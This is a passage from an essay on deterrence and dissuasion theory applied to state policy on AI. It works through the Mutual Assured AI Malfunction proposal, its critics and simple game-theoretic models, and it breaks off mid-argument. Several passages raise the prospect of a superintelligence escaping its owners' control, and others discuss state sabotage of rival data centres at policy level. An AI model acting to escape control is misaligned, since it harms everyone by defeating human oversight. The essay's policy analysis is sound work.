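# Deterrence, assurance and dissuasion as goals of state policy toward AI capabilities

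## The three goals, and why AI is a hard case for them

Deterrence, assurance and dissuasion are aims that a government can pursue toward other governments without going to war with them. Deterring a state means persuading it not to do something by making it expect punishment or failure. Assuring an ally means convincing it that it will have protection and need not provide its own. Dissuading a rival means discouraging it from acquiring a capability by making the attempt look costly or futile. Governments now want to deter rivals from using artificial intelligence to attack, coerce or spy on them, to keep the trust of allies who fear such attacks, and to dissuade rivals from building the most threatening AI systems.

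The three terms come from US defense policy and predate modern AI. The US Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* of September 2001 set four goals: assuring allies and friends, dissuading future military competition, deterring threats and coercion against US interests and, if deterrence failed, decisively defeating any adversary. Dissuasion was the new goal. The department expected to achieve it through research, testing and demonstrations, and by keeping its lead in key areas of military power.

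The *National Defense Strategy of the United States of America* of March 2005 gave short definitions. The United States would assure allies by showing its resolve to honour its commitments to them. It would dissuade potential adversaries from adopting threatening "capabilities, methods, and ambitions", chiefly by sustaining its own military advantages. It would deter by keeping capable forces that could deploy rapidly and, when necessary, by showing the will to settle conflicts on favourable terms. The confusion continued after these definitions, and the summary of *Dissuasion Strategy*, a 2008 study from the think tank Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, still lists the difference between dissuasion and deterrence among the questions to settle.

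### Dissuasion, deterrence and denial of inputs

Deterrence and dissuasion can be distinguished by the state of relations between the two countries. In *Dissuasion as a Strategic Concept*, a December 2002 paper for the US National Defense University, Kugler reserved deterrence for an enemy that already has both the intention and the means to attack. He applied dissuasion to more ambiguous relations, in which two countries are wary of each other but nobody expects a war. The dissuading state makes clear that it will frustrate hostile steps with countermeasures, rather than threatening retaliation. Kugler was thinking mainly of China.

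Krepinevich (2006), in *Dissuasion Strategy*, an earlier report for the Pentagon with the same title as the CSBA study, distinguished dissuasion from deterrence by how far a rival's capability has developed. He called dissuasion a kind of "pre-deterrence". It means making a target expect higher costs or smaller benefits from developing, expanding or transferring a capability, whereas deterrence concerns its use. Dissuasion no longer applies once a rival has fielded a robust capability. In his reading of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, the United States dissuaded the Soviet Union from building up its missile force on the island and deterred it from firing the launchers that already worked.

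Kugler and Krepinevich disagree about how to treat a bitter enemy that has not yet built the weapon. Kugler would deter it, while Krepinevich would dissuade it. Krepinevich's distinction is more useful for AI because it depends on whether a capability exists, not on relations between the states. But it is harder to tell when an AI capability begins to exist. A warship enters service on a known date, whereas a general-purpose AI model that writes accounting software one day can look for holes in a power company's network the next, with no public event to mark the change.

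Denial of inputs differs from dissuasion in that it makes a rival unable to build a capability, whatever it wants, for instance by withholding chips. Krepinevich does not separate the two. He lists export controls among the tools of dissuasion because, although the international groups that control nuclear, chemical, biological and missile technology are "far from foolproof" at blocking transfers, they have made such weapons slower and more expensive to acquire. He also counts Rome's destruction of Carthage as dissuasion because of the impression it left on others, though for Carthage itself it was denial. The distinction matters when controls can be evaded, because a government that still wants a weapon will buy smuggled parts, while one that has lost interest will not.

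A simple test captures the logic of dissuasion. Let *q* be the chance that a rival's project succeeds, *V* the value of success to the rival, and *K* the cost of trying. The rival builds when

*qV* > *K*

With *q* = 0.5 and *V* = 100, the project is worth 50 to the rival, so a cost of 60 stops it but a cost of 20 does not. Much of the difficulty is that all three quantities are the rival's own estimates. Krepinevich warned that culture, bureaucratic rivalry and stress can make a target's calculations quite different from those American officials would make on its behalf.

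Most of Krepinevich's historical cases are attempts to change one of these numbers. Britain's launch of the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 raised *K* for Germany, because the ship outclassed everything the German navy had planned and the Kiel Canal was too narrow for ships of that size. By Krepinevich's account, this delayed the German navy by about a year. But Germany decided to match the ship anyway and pay to widen the canal, so the higher cost did not dissuade it. Some critics at the time argued that *Dreadnought* helped Germany by making older battleships, in which Britain had a large lead, obsolete. Krepinevich replies that other navies were already moving toward such ships.

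A show of strength can also push *V* the wrong way. At a Moscow air display in July 1955, ten new Soviet bombers flew past the stand, circled out of sight, picked up eight more and flew past again. American air force intelligence forecast that the Soviets would have 600 to 700 of them by the end of the decade, and Congress added nearly $1 billion to the air force budget. Krepinevich thinks the Soviets may have wanted to deter a preventive war, in which the United States would attack before the Soviet Union grew stronger. But he notes that the display led the Americans to build up their own bomber fleet instead of dissuading them from competing. Kugler feared that heavy-handed dissuasion would similarly drive other countries to arm, to look for cheap ways around the stronger side's advantages, and to combine against it.

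Being first also carries a less obvious risk. A country that demonstrates a new capability shows its followers that it is possible and helps them avoid dead ends, which raises *q* and lowers *K* for them. For this reason, the Royal Navy pretended not to be interested in torpedoes and submarines in the late nineteenth century while secretly funding research on both. AI companies do roughly the opposite whenever they launch a model, since they publicize what it can do.

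### Threats and the promises inside them

Deterrence can work by punishment or by denial, which *The Role of Deterrence, Assurance and Dissuasion* (Bunn and Mies, 2008) describes as the power to hurt and the power to deny. If a rival launched an AI-assisted attack on a hospital network, sanctions or a counterattack would be punishment, while well-defended software that defeated the intrusion would be denial. Deterrence by denial makes the attack fail but leaves the rival in possession of its AI, whereas denial of inputs aims to leave the rival without such AI. The 2005 strategy placed growing weight on deterrence by denial because in many situations the United States would not want to absorb a heavy blow before responding.

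The economist and strategist Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the threat "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it carries the promise "And if you stop I won't". A threat is meant to give somebody a choice, and a person who expects to be shot either way has none. Both the threat and the promise therefore have to be credible, meaning that the other side believes them. Schelling added that an enemy who thinks an attack is coming regardless has more reason to strike, and to do it sooner.

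His point fits into one line of algebra. Suppose that a state gains *B* from a hostile act. It expects punishment *H* with probability *c* if it acts, and with probability *e* even if it abstains. Acting is worth *B* − *cH* to it, and abstaining is worth −*eH*. Deterrence holds when abstaining is the better of the two, that is, when

(*c* − *e*)*H* > *B*

If *B* = 40, *H* = 100, *c* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.1, the left side is 50 and the threat deters. If *e* rises to 0.3, the left side drops to 30 and the threat fails, even though the punishment is just as harsh and just as likely to follow the act. If *e* equals *c*, no punishment is large enough to deter. A government whose threat is failing may therefore need to widen the gap between *c* and *e* rather than threaten a harsher punishment.

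Denial works by reducing *B*. If better defences halve the odds that the attack succeeds, the expected gain falls from 40 to 20, and even the distrustful rival with *e* = 0.3 holds back, since 30 is more than 20. An attraction of denial is that it requires less trust. Bunn and Mies build their account of deterrence from similar pieces: what the adversary thinks it would gain and lose by acting or by restraint, and how likely it thinks the act is to succeed. They give rewards for restraint, such as economic aid or diplomatic recognition, more weight than they have in the formula. They cite the US intelligence estimate of December 2007, which judged that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003 mainly because of international pressure, and that some mix of pressure and opportunity might prolong the halt.

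The probability *c* combines two beliefs, that the victim will discover who did it and that the victim will then carry out its threat. Officials can weaken the second belief by what they say long after a crisis. Before the Gulf War of 1991, President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of a "terrible price" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, and many people credit the implied nuclear threat with restraining him. Several of the officials involved, including Bush, later wrote that they had never intended to use nuclear weapons. Bunn and Mies infer that the same threat would be less credible if made again.

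Schelling also separated deterrence from compellence, which means making an opponent do something or stop doing it. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely if it is clear what would trigger it, but a compellent threat needs a deadline and a definition of how much compliance is enough. The promise that compliance will end the pressure is also harder to believe, because an opponent who gives way once may face a second demand. Schelling noted that a threat meant to halt something already under way has many of the same problems. The AI projects that worry governments are already running, and this is one of the difficulties for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposed state of affairs in which rivals hold back from a bid for AI dominance because each expects the other to sabotage it.

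### Assurance and reassurance

Writers use "assurance" and "reassurance" loosely. The 2001 Review applies assurance only to allies and friends, while Bunn and Mies define it to include adversaries as well. Ngô Di Lân, in a commentary on AI for RUSI, a British defence institute, uses "reassurance" for messages to both partners and rivals. Separating the two terms is clearer. Assurance convinces allies that they will be protected, and reassurance convinces a rival that it will come to no harm if it holds back. In the formula, reassurance is anything that lowers *e*.

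The National Interest's *America’s Delicate Dance Between Deterrence and Assurance* says that an ally usually receives a positive guarantee, a promise to do something, while an adversary generally receives a negative one, a promise to refrain. An adversary that doubts its guarantee may strike first or arm faster. An ally that doubts its guarantee may decide to arm itself, which is why Bunn and Mies tie assurance so closely to the spread of nuclear weapons.

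States can also put pressure on their allies. According to DefenceTalk's *Think Tank Advocates DoD Dissuasion Initiative* (2008), which carries the announcement of the CSBA study, the United States pushed Taiwan in the 1970s to abandon a secret nuclear programme by threatening to withdraw its support for civilian nuclear power there and its commitment to defend the island. The threat presumably did little to reassure Taiwan about that commitment.

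### What an AI capability consists of

By late 2026, frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) can do skilled computer security work with little supervision, including finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. A state needs several things to use such a model against another state, and some are much easier for a rival to copy than others.

| Part | What it is | Can a rival copy it? |
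|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The file of numbers that holds what a trained model has learned | Yes, as quickly as any large file, once someone publishes or steals it |
| Data | The text, code and records that developers train the model on | Mostly, though some collections are private |
| Chips | The specialised processors that train and run the model | No. A state has to buy, smuggle or manufacture them |
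| Power | Electricity for the data centres | No. It takes generating plants and grid connections |
| Skilled people | Researchers, engineers and, for hostile use, experienced hackers | No, but a state can hire them, and their methods travel in papers and conversation |
| Access to targets | Knowledge of unrepaired flaws, stolen passwords, a foothold in a network | In part. Knowledge of a flaw spreads easily, but it loses its value when the owner repairs the system |

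Rivals can copy the learned part without stealing it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. A rival can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation, and so acquire part of that model's ability without access to its weights.

Copying makes dissuasion harder because it lowers a rival's cost of acquiring a capability. Training a frontier model is expensive, but a state that obtains the finished weights avoids that expense and pays only for the chips and power to run them. In the earlier example, copying lowers *K* from 60 to 20, while what the rival hopes to gain stays the same. How fast copying happens in practice, and how far behind the leaders it leaves the copiers, are empirical questions. But a policy that relies on the cost of building a model to dissuade rivals has to account for those that copy one instead.

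Holding a capability at risk is a lever with the same weakness. Krepinevich argued that a rival may forgo a weapon if it expects to lose it on the first day of a war, and he pointed to Iraq's navy in 1991, when 143 of its 178 vessels were damaged or destroyed. An attacker could destroy a data centre in this way, but if a model's weights were backed up in three countries, the attacker could never be sure of having found every copy.

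*V* is also awkward, because Krepinevich's framework deals with weapons such as ballistic missiles, which have little value to a government except as weapons. Governments want advanced AI for economic growth, medicine and administration as well as for war. Even if an adversary made every military application worthless, a rival would still have good reason to build it. These other uses also make it hard for a rival to show restraint. From outside, a data centre that serves hospitals looks much like one that serves an intelligence agency, so a state that has held back may expect to be punished anyway (a high *e*).

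Hostile use through computer networks can also lower *c*. Suppose a victim has a 75 per cent chance of identifying its attacker, and the attacker thinks the victim is 80 per cent likely to retaliate if it identifies them. Multiplying these gives the *c* of 0.6 used above. If AI helps the attacker hide and the chance of identification falls to 50 per cent, *c* becomes 0.4. With *e* at 0.1, the left side of the inequality is then 30 against a gain of 40, so the threat no longer deters. AI may also help investigators, so it could raise *c* instead.

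Protection against AI is hard to see, which makes it difficult to assure allies. In 2001 the Pentagon called American forces stationed abroad one of the most profound symbols of commitment, and Schelling observed that nobody could mistake what the Western garrison in Berlin was there to resist. A promise to defend an ally's networks, or to share a powerful model with it in a crisis, provides no comparable visible sign of commitment.

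## The case for threatening a rival's AI project, and the case against

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the best-known plan for keeping rivals from building the most dangerous AI in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their paper introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a standoff in which fear of sabotage holds rivals back. They call it deterrence, but by Krepinevich's distinction it is closer to dissuasion, because the threat is meant to stop rivals from building a capability rather than from using it.

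### From superintelligence to sabotage

The argument begins with what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect superintelligence to speed up weapons research of every kind. That state might gain cyberweapons or drones that could subdue opponents without disturbing nuclear deterrence. It might even overcome nuclear deterrence and achieve a "strategic monopoly", either by finding other states' missile submarines and mobile launchers or by shooting down the missiles they fired in retaliation.

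A lead of that size could come from what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. They imagine an owner running 10,000 copies of a system that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of work would take a year. At that rate, a country that started its recursion six months before its rival would be five years' worth of research ahead when the rival began.

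The owner might also lose control of the resulting AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is highly likely if anyone starts a full-speed recursion with existing safeguards, and it would endanger every country, including the one responsible. A rival therefore has reason to fear for its survival whether or not the leader stays in control. Promises do little to help, because even a sincere promise doesn't protect against an accident. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances that superintelligence would serve only peaceful purposes.

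The next claim is that wrecking a project is much easier than protecting it. Training a frontier model requires an enormous data centre, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that nobody can currently defend one above ground against hypersonic missiles. Building it underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A rival could also act during the years of construction, or threaten something unrelated to AI.

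They conclude that a government that sees all this will expect to lose any project that looks like a bid for monopoly, and so will not start one. The resulting stalemate could postpone superintelligence. They don't want the stalemate to last for decades, and hope states will use the time to develop ways of checking on each other.

Hendrycks and colleagues favour MAIM partly because they think the alternatives are worse. They argue that if governments impose no restrictions, terrorists will get hold of dangerous models. They also argue that a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armed forces want the same abilities that would trigger the pause, such as hacking, and because nobody could verify that the others had stopped. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has suggested a government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and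 colleagues object that Chinese satellites would easily spot such a facility and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ substantially. Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on disabling a project before it succeeds. In the earlier test for dissuasion, a rival builds when *qV* > *K*, and sabotage works mainly by lowering *q*, the rival's chance of success.

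### The escalation ladder and its safeguards

A state can sabotage a rival's AI project without attacking it physically. Hendrycks and colleagues sketch an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. Physical attacks on the same sites come next, though they think these are probably unnecessary. At the top are wider hostilities, including large-scale attacks on many data centres and threats to assets outside the AI industry.

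Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend ways to stop a limited attack from growing into a war. Each side should make its escalation ladder known in advance, so nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a training project for the start of a general offensive. States should put large data centres in remote places, as they once did with missile silos, so that an attack on them would not hit cities. They should also let rivals inspect their facilities, which would help rivals tell a destabilising project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots. The precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show that they were not hiding missile deployments. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets, though they admit this is speculative.

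Hendrycks and colleagues' most demanding recommendation is that states agree not to fortify their data centres. They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable. The comparison is imperfect because the two superpowers left their cities exposed but kept submarines that could retaliate. A government that left its data centres unfortified would be exposing the valuable asset itself. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to guard their model weights against terrorists, so a laboratory would have to be secure enough to keep out a criminal gang and open enough for a foreign intelligence service to follow its work.

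These measures are recommendations, whereas the claim that states will sabotage one another is a prediction. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the two in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. His "descriptive MAIM" is the prediction that Chinese threats or attacks will keep the United States from developing artificial superintelligence (ASI) on its own. His "normative MAIM" is the view that the safest likely path is for the two countries to advance slowly together under the continued threat of sabotage, and that people should try to bring this about. Someone could accept the prediction and still think the outcome would be terrible.

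The threat deters a rival only if several conditions hold. The threatening state must detect the project in time, and both sides must know roughly which step would provoke an attack. The attack must work, and the attacker must be willing to accept the rival's response. Finally, a state that holds back must be safer than if it had gone ahead.

### Seeing the project in time

Jason Ross Arnold challenged the first of these conditions in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold supports the general idea of MAIM but finds four problems with the monitoring it requires.

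One problem is that governments may watch the wrong signs of progress. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to count, but a new algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter just as much. Arnold's example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. A count of Chinese data centres would not have predicted R1, which cost considerably less to build than American frontier models and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

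If a laboratory puts a breakthrough to use within days, a rival's analysts could also still be arguing over the first reports when it is too late to act. There are also many places to watch. Arnold counted at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models in the United States and several more in allied Europe, many with staff at more than one site. He thought monitoring was easier for China in 2025 because security at American laboratories was so lax and Chinese firms were harder to infiltrate, even though they published more of their models.

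Finally, he argues that spying can itself start a crisis. A spy who can judge how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, and the victim cannot tell which the spy came to do. States would also have good reason to spread false information that makes their own projects look less advanced.

These problems can lead to false alarms and missed warnings. The United States might notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, conclude that China was racing for superintelligence, and sabotage the project. Or American spies might overlook a powerful new model design until China had an unbeatable lead.

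Suppose, for illustration, that 5 out of 100 suspicious projects are real bids for dominance, and that an intelligence agency flags 90 per cent of the real bids and 10 per cent of the innocent projects. On average it will flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 innocent projects, so about two alarms in three will be false. If its government attacks every flagged project, a state with an innocent project still has a one in ten chance of being attacked. This is *e* in the earlier deterrence formula, the chance of punishment despite restraint, and the threat becomes less effective as *e* rises. Missing real bids also weakens the threat, because it lowers *c*, the chance that a real bid brings punishment.

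If the agency sounded the alarm on weaker evidence, it could catch more real bids, but it would also flag more innocent projects. Arnold points out that if superintelligence brings lasting dominance, missing a real bid is an existential mistake, which gives a frightened government reason to act on thin evidence. Its rival can work this out too, and may attack first.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the AI race rather than MAIM. They argue that states would spy on each other and misread what they found with or without the doctrine, and that inspections would at least reduce the errors. They are right that states would fear each other's projects anyway. But a government that has adopted MAIM will also have prepared its attacks in advance and told its rival to expect them, which leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false. Inspections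 would help most, but they require the consent of the inspected state.

Delaney is more hopeful that states can see a rival's progress. He expects China to follow American projects closely through espionage, and he thinks AI will probably improve over months or years rather than days once it starts to automate its own development. But he worries that Chinese analysts might know exactly what an American laboratory was doing and still fail to predict the result, particularly since many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

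### Knowing where the line is

A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but an AI project becomes dangerous gradually. Delaney notes that the United States could expand its data centres and training projects in steps so small that China never saw one that justified an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would draw the red line at an intelligence recursion, but companies hand research over to AI systems gradually, and it is hard to say when humans have stopped doing the work.

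David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from superintelligence, objects that this line may also come too late. He thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. If so, MAIM would need a line at some stage before AI systems can take over the research. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if a recursion proved too close to the danger. They thereby concede much of his point, because an earlier line would forbid work that is less obviously threatening and has more ordinary uses.

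Supporters of such threats also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian pilots, who fly more cautiously near NATO countries because they might be shot down, even though no one has published the exact rule for when that would happen.

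These examples show that a vague threat can work, but in both of them the two sides know what the forbidden act looks like, and only the response is unclear. Everyone would notice a national blackout, and a pilot knows when he has crossed a border. In AI research, the forbidden act itself is hard to recognise, and a government cannot deliberately stay behind a line if it doesn't know that it is approaching one. The absence of a national blackout is also weak evidence that the threat worked, since rivals may not have wanted to black out the United States in peacetime.

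Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threat can be too vague. They say that a rival would learn very little from a threat to attack at the arrival of "AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that performs at a human level across a wide range of tasks, but people disagree about when a system would qualify. If talks fail to settle what is acceptable, they would use the first minor acts of sabotage to signal that a project has gone too far. The target would then learn where the line was only after crossing it, and it may misinterpret the signal.

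### Whether sabotage would stop the work

MAIM is more convincing on whether a state could sabotage a rival's AI project, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier development depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. In 2025 they also considered security at most laboratories remarkably lax, and thought a powerful state could block the fragile supply chain for the best chips for months or years. Delaney agrees that computing power is centralised and relatively easy to damage. He says a determined leader could spread the training across many sites or harden them, but this would take time and money and might give China a chance to catch up.

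Being able to damage a project may not be enough to dissuade its owner, however. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy research organisation, raised this objection in an early commentary on MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state that gives up its programme voluntarily loses about as much as it would in an attack, so it might as well carry on and hope the programme survives. Abecassis similarly argues that sabotage would not hurt a dedicated rival enough to make it give up, which implies that the threat would have to include some penalty beyond losing the project.

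The test for dissuasion is harder to meet when the project is worth more to the rival. Take a project with a 0.5 chance of success, a value of 100 if it succeeds and a cost of 20. If sabotage works seven times in ten, the chance of success falls to 0.15 and the expected value to 15, which is less than the cost, so the rival gives up. But superintelligence is supposedly worth far more than an ordinary weapon. If its value is 1,000 and the cost is the same, the expected value after sabotage is still 150. Sabotage would have to work more than 96 times in 100 for the rival to give up.

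The argument for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) partly undermines itself. The more decisive an advantage superintelligence would give, the more reason a state has to sabotage a rival's project, but the rival also has more reason to keep trying. Fear of losing control of superintelligence could make it less attractive to every state, so a government that took that fear seriously would need less threatening.

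Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races regardless. Threats tied to a recursion might push it toward less risky methods. It would also have to divert money from research to protection. If it fortified its data centres and refused to talk, its rivals would know that its intentions were belligerent and could consider "sober next steps".

The first two benefits are plausible, though they amount to steering and slowing a rival rather than stopping it. The third is doubtful because MAIM gives every state a reason to expect sabotage, and so to protect its data centres, whether it wants AI for world domination or for civilian uses such as health care. Fortification would therefore be weak evidence of a government's intentions.

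### Whether the attacker would accept the risk

Delaney thinks China might well refrain from attacking American AI facilities even if it feared the worst. A missile strike on American soil could bring fierce retaliation, and no two nuclear powers have fought a major war directly against each other. AI facilities also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so the United States might see an attack on them as the start of something larger. But governments put their own survival first and sometimes take great risks for it.

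The danger depends heavily on where an attack falls on the escalation ladder. States already hack each other, and Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI or to prepare attacks on it. They expect attitudes to harsher measures to change as officials grasp what superintelligence would mean, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. The history of state sabotage and strikes is better evidence on this point than an analogy. But governments would clearly be readiest to launch the mildest attacks, which would probably delay a rival the least.

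An attacker could try to escape retaliation by hiding its involvement. In an earlier critique, Peter Wildeford and Delaney objected that victims may not be able to identify their attacker. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not need attribution, because a developer that expects sabotage has reason to hold back no matter who might carry it out. That is true of the general risk, but it does not fit well with their hope that early, limited attacks will communicate a rival's growing alarm. To send that message, the attacker has to identify itself, because anonymous sabotage might look like the work of a criminal or even a technical fault.

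Rehman and his colleagues call the threat to sabotage superintelligence projects "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that resisting it is self-defence. The dispute matters because a government deciding whether to retaliate will ask whether it was the victim of aggression. American leaders who believed they were running a lawful commercial project would probably see sabotage of it as aggression.

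The argument also depends heavily on whether superintelligence could neutralize nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon expects the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons to survive. In another essay in the volume, Burdette and his co-authors think that preventive war is unlikely. Delaney offers his own reason to expect retaliation to remain possible, which is that governments can keep nuclear command systems physically separate from outside networks, and even a very clever attack on an arsenal might leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

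If that is right, it weakens the case for MAIM in two ways. China would have less reason to attack an American project, because it could still protect itself from the worst after losing the race. It would also have more reason to fear the consequences of attacking, because the United States has nuclear weapons too. China would still have some motive for sabotage, though, because surviving warheads would not protect it from economic decline or from an AI that had escaped everyone's control.

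### Whether holding back is safe

Schelling's point that every threat needs a promise applies especially to MAIM. A state that gives up a superintelligence project must believe that its rivals will then leave it alone and that they will not build superintelligence themselves. Otherwise it would avoid the risk of sabotage but be certain to fall behind.

Delaney expects the attacker to offer some restraint too. If China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, the United States would probably escalate. But he thinks a Chinese government worried enough to attack would likely be willing to slow down as well, and the United States would accept a joint slowdown much more readily than a surrender. He also considers whether the United States could continue alone and promise not to overthrow the Chinese government afterwards. It might, for example, train its models to refuse to help topple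 foreign governments. He doubts that it would constrain itself that much, and no one could hold it to the promise after it had won.

The rest of *Superintelligence Strategy* makes restraint harder to recognise. Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to compete by building AI chips at home and adding AI to their armed forces, without bidding for dominance. A government could follow this advice in good faith and still alarm its rivals, since the same chips can also support a bid for dominance. Restraint therefore depends heavily on inspections. Without them, as Delaney notes, each side will feel pressure to break out in secret before the other does.

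### Delaney's odds

Few writers on this subject put numbers on their beliefs, so Delaney's estimates are useful even though they are only one person's judgement. He casts China as the potential attacker and the United States as the leader, and divides the prediction into three claims:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | About 70% |
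| If so, China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 per cent. The result is sensitive to modest changes. It would be 51 per cent if each claim were given 80 per cent, and 12.5 per cent if each were given 50. The estimate is also for something weaker than his own statement of descriptive MAIM. It covers dynamics that slow AI development by six months or more, and a leader could be delayed by six months and still reach superintelligence alone.

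Delaney assesses whether MAIM is desirable by comparing a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without interference. The choice depends on how bad the war would be, how much the extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how one feels about sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept a risk of strikes to get one, but someone who fears nuclear winter above all would not.

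The two positions lead to almost opposite policies. A supporter of MAIM would build data centres in remote places, stop short of the strongest cybersecurity, and try to make China more worried about superintelligence. A supporter of an American race to superintelligence would harden the data centres and promise severe retaliation for any attack. Delaney thinks both should pay for research into verification, since either might one day want an agreement it could verify.

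### If China came first

Most writers in this debate imagine that the United States leads and China decides to attack. Jacob Stokes reversed the roles in *Superpowers and AGI*, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in August 2026. Stokes, who once worked on Vice President Joe Biden's national security staff, mainly considered what the United States should do if China were about to reach AGI first.

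His premises are less dramatic than those of MAIM. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) reports his argument that reaching AGI first would not automatically bring supremacy, because a country would still have to turn it into economic growth, political influence and military power. That would give the country in second place some time. He also says that China has not made AGI a formal national goal, though its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths toward it, and that it is investing heavily in robots as a possible alternative route. Like Arnold, he considers AI harder to monitor than a nuclear programme. Chips, power and skilled staff all have civilian uses, so finding them does not prove a secret project exists.

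Stokes considers increasingly risky options, from diplomacy and faster American development to espionage, sabotage and finally missiles and bombs. He thinks sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He calls physical attacks the most dangerous option, and his recommendations stop well short of them. He advises the government to run a scenario exercise on intervening against a Chinese project, and to prepare to reverse-engineer or steal Chinese AGI. Theft could close the gap while leaving China's project intact.

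The press coverage did not dwell on this distinction. TechRadar's headline, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented an item on his list as a proposal. In *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, China's state-run Global Times called talk of force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that such ideas could later enter official American policy. A think tank cannot threaten anyone on behalf of the United States, but if Chinese officials read the report in the same way, they may come to expect an attack whatever they do, which would give them less reason to hold back.

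Mueller, one of the RAND critics, has since helped to develop a different approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, rather than aim to win the race or try to limit its pace. The goal is to avoid disaster whichever way the technology develops. This form of deterrence by denial does not require anyone to identify a superintelligence project in time or to bomb a data centre, but it would offer little protection if superintelligence proved as overwhelming as Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

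## What formal models say about threats and races

Much of the dispute over MAIM rests on guesses about how a government would react if a rival seemed about to win. Formal models make such guesses explicit. The modeller lists the players, their choices and what each outcome is worth to them, and then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. The modeller can use this to show that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions, and how far they can change before it no longer does, but needs other evidence to show that the assumptions are true. Nobody has measured what superintelligence would be worth to a government, so the numbers in these models illustrate the logic and are not estimates.

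### Why a declining state may fight now

War destroys wealth, so both sides would usually prefer some peaceful division of the stakes to fighting. They may fight anyway because each misjudges the other's strength or resolve. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains how war can start even when both sides are fully informed. The cause is a commitment problem, in which one side doubts the other's promise because the other will have reason to break it once it grows stronger.

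Suppose two states divide a pie worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. A war destroys a tenth of whatever is left to divide, and the winner takes the rest. The rising state has a 10 per cent chance of winning a war this year but 90 per cent next year. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.62. If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole pie, worth 1. Next year the rising state could expect 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 from a war and will not settle for less, which leaves the declining state at most 0.19. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.19, so the declining state attacks now.

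Both states would do better under a treaty that gave the declining state 1.7 and the rising state 0.3 than in a war this year, from which the rising state can expect only 0.18. But the declining state would have to collect 0.7 of its 1.7 next year, when the rising state could break the treaty and fight for 0.81.

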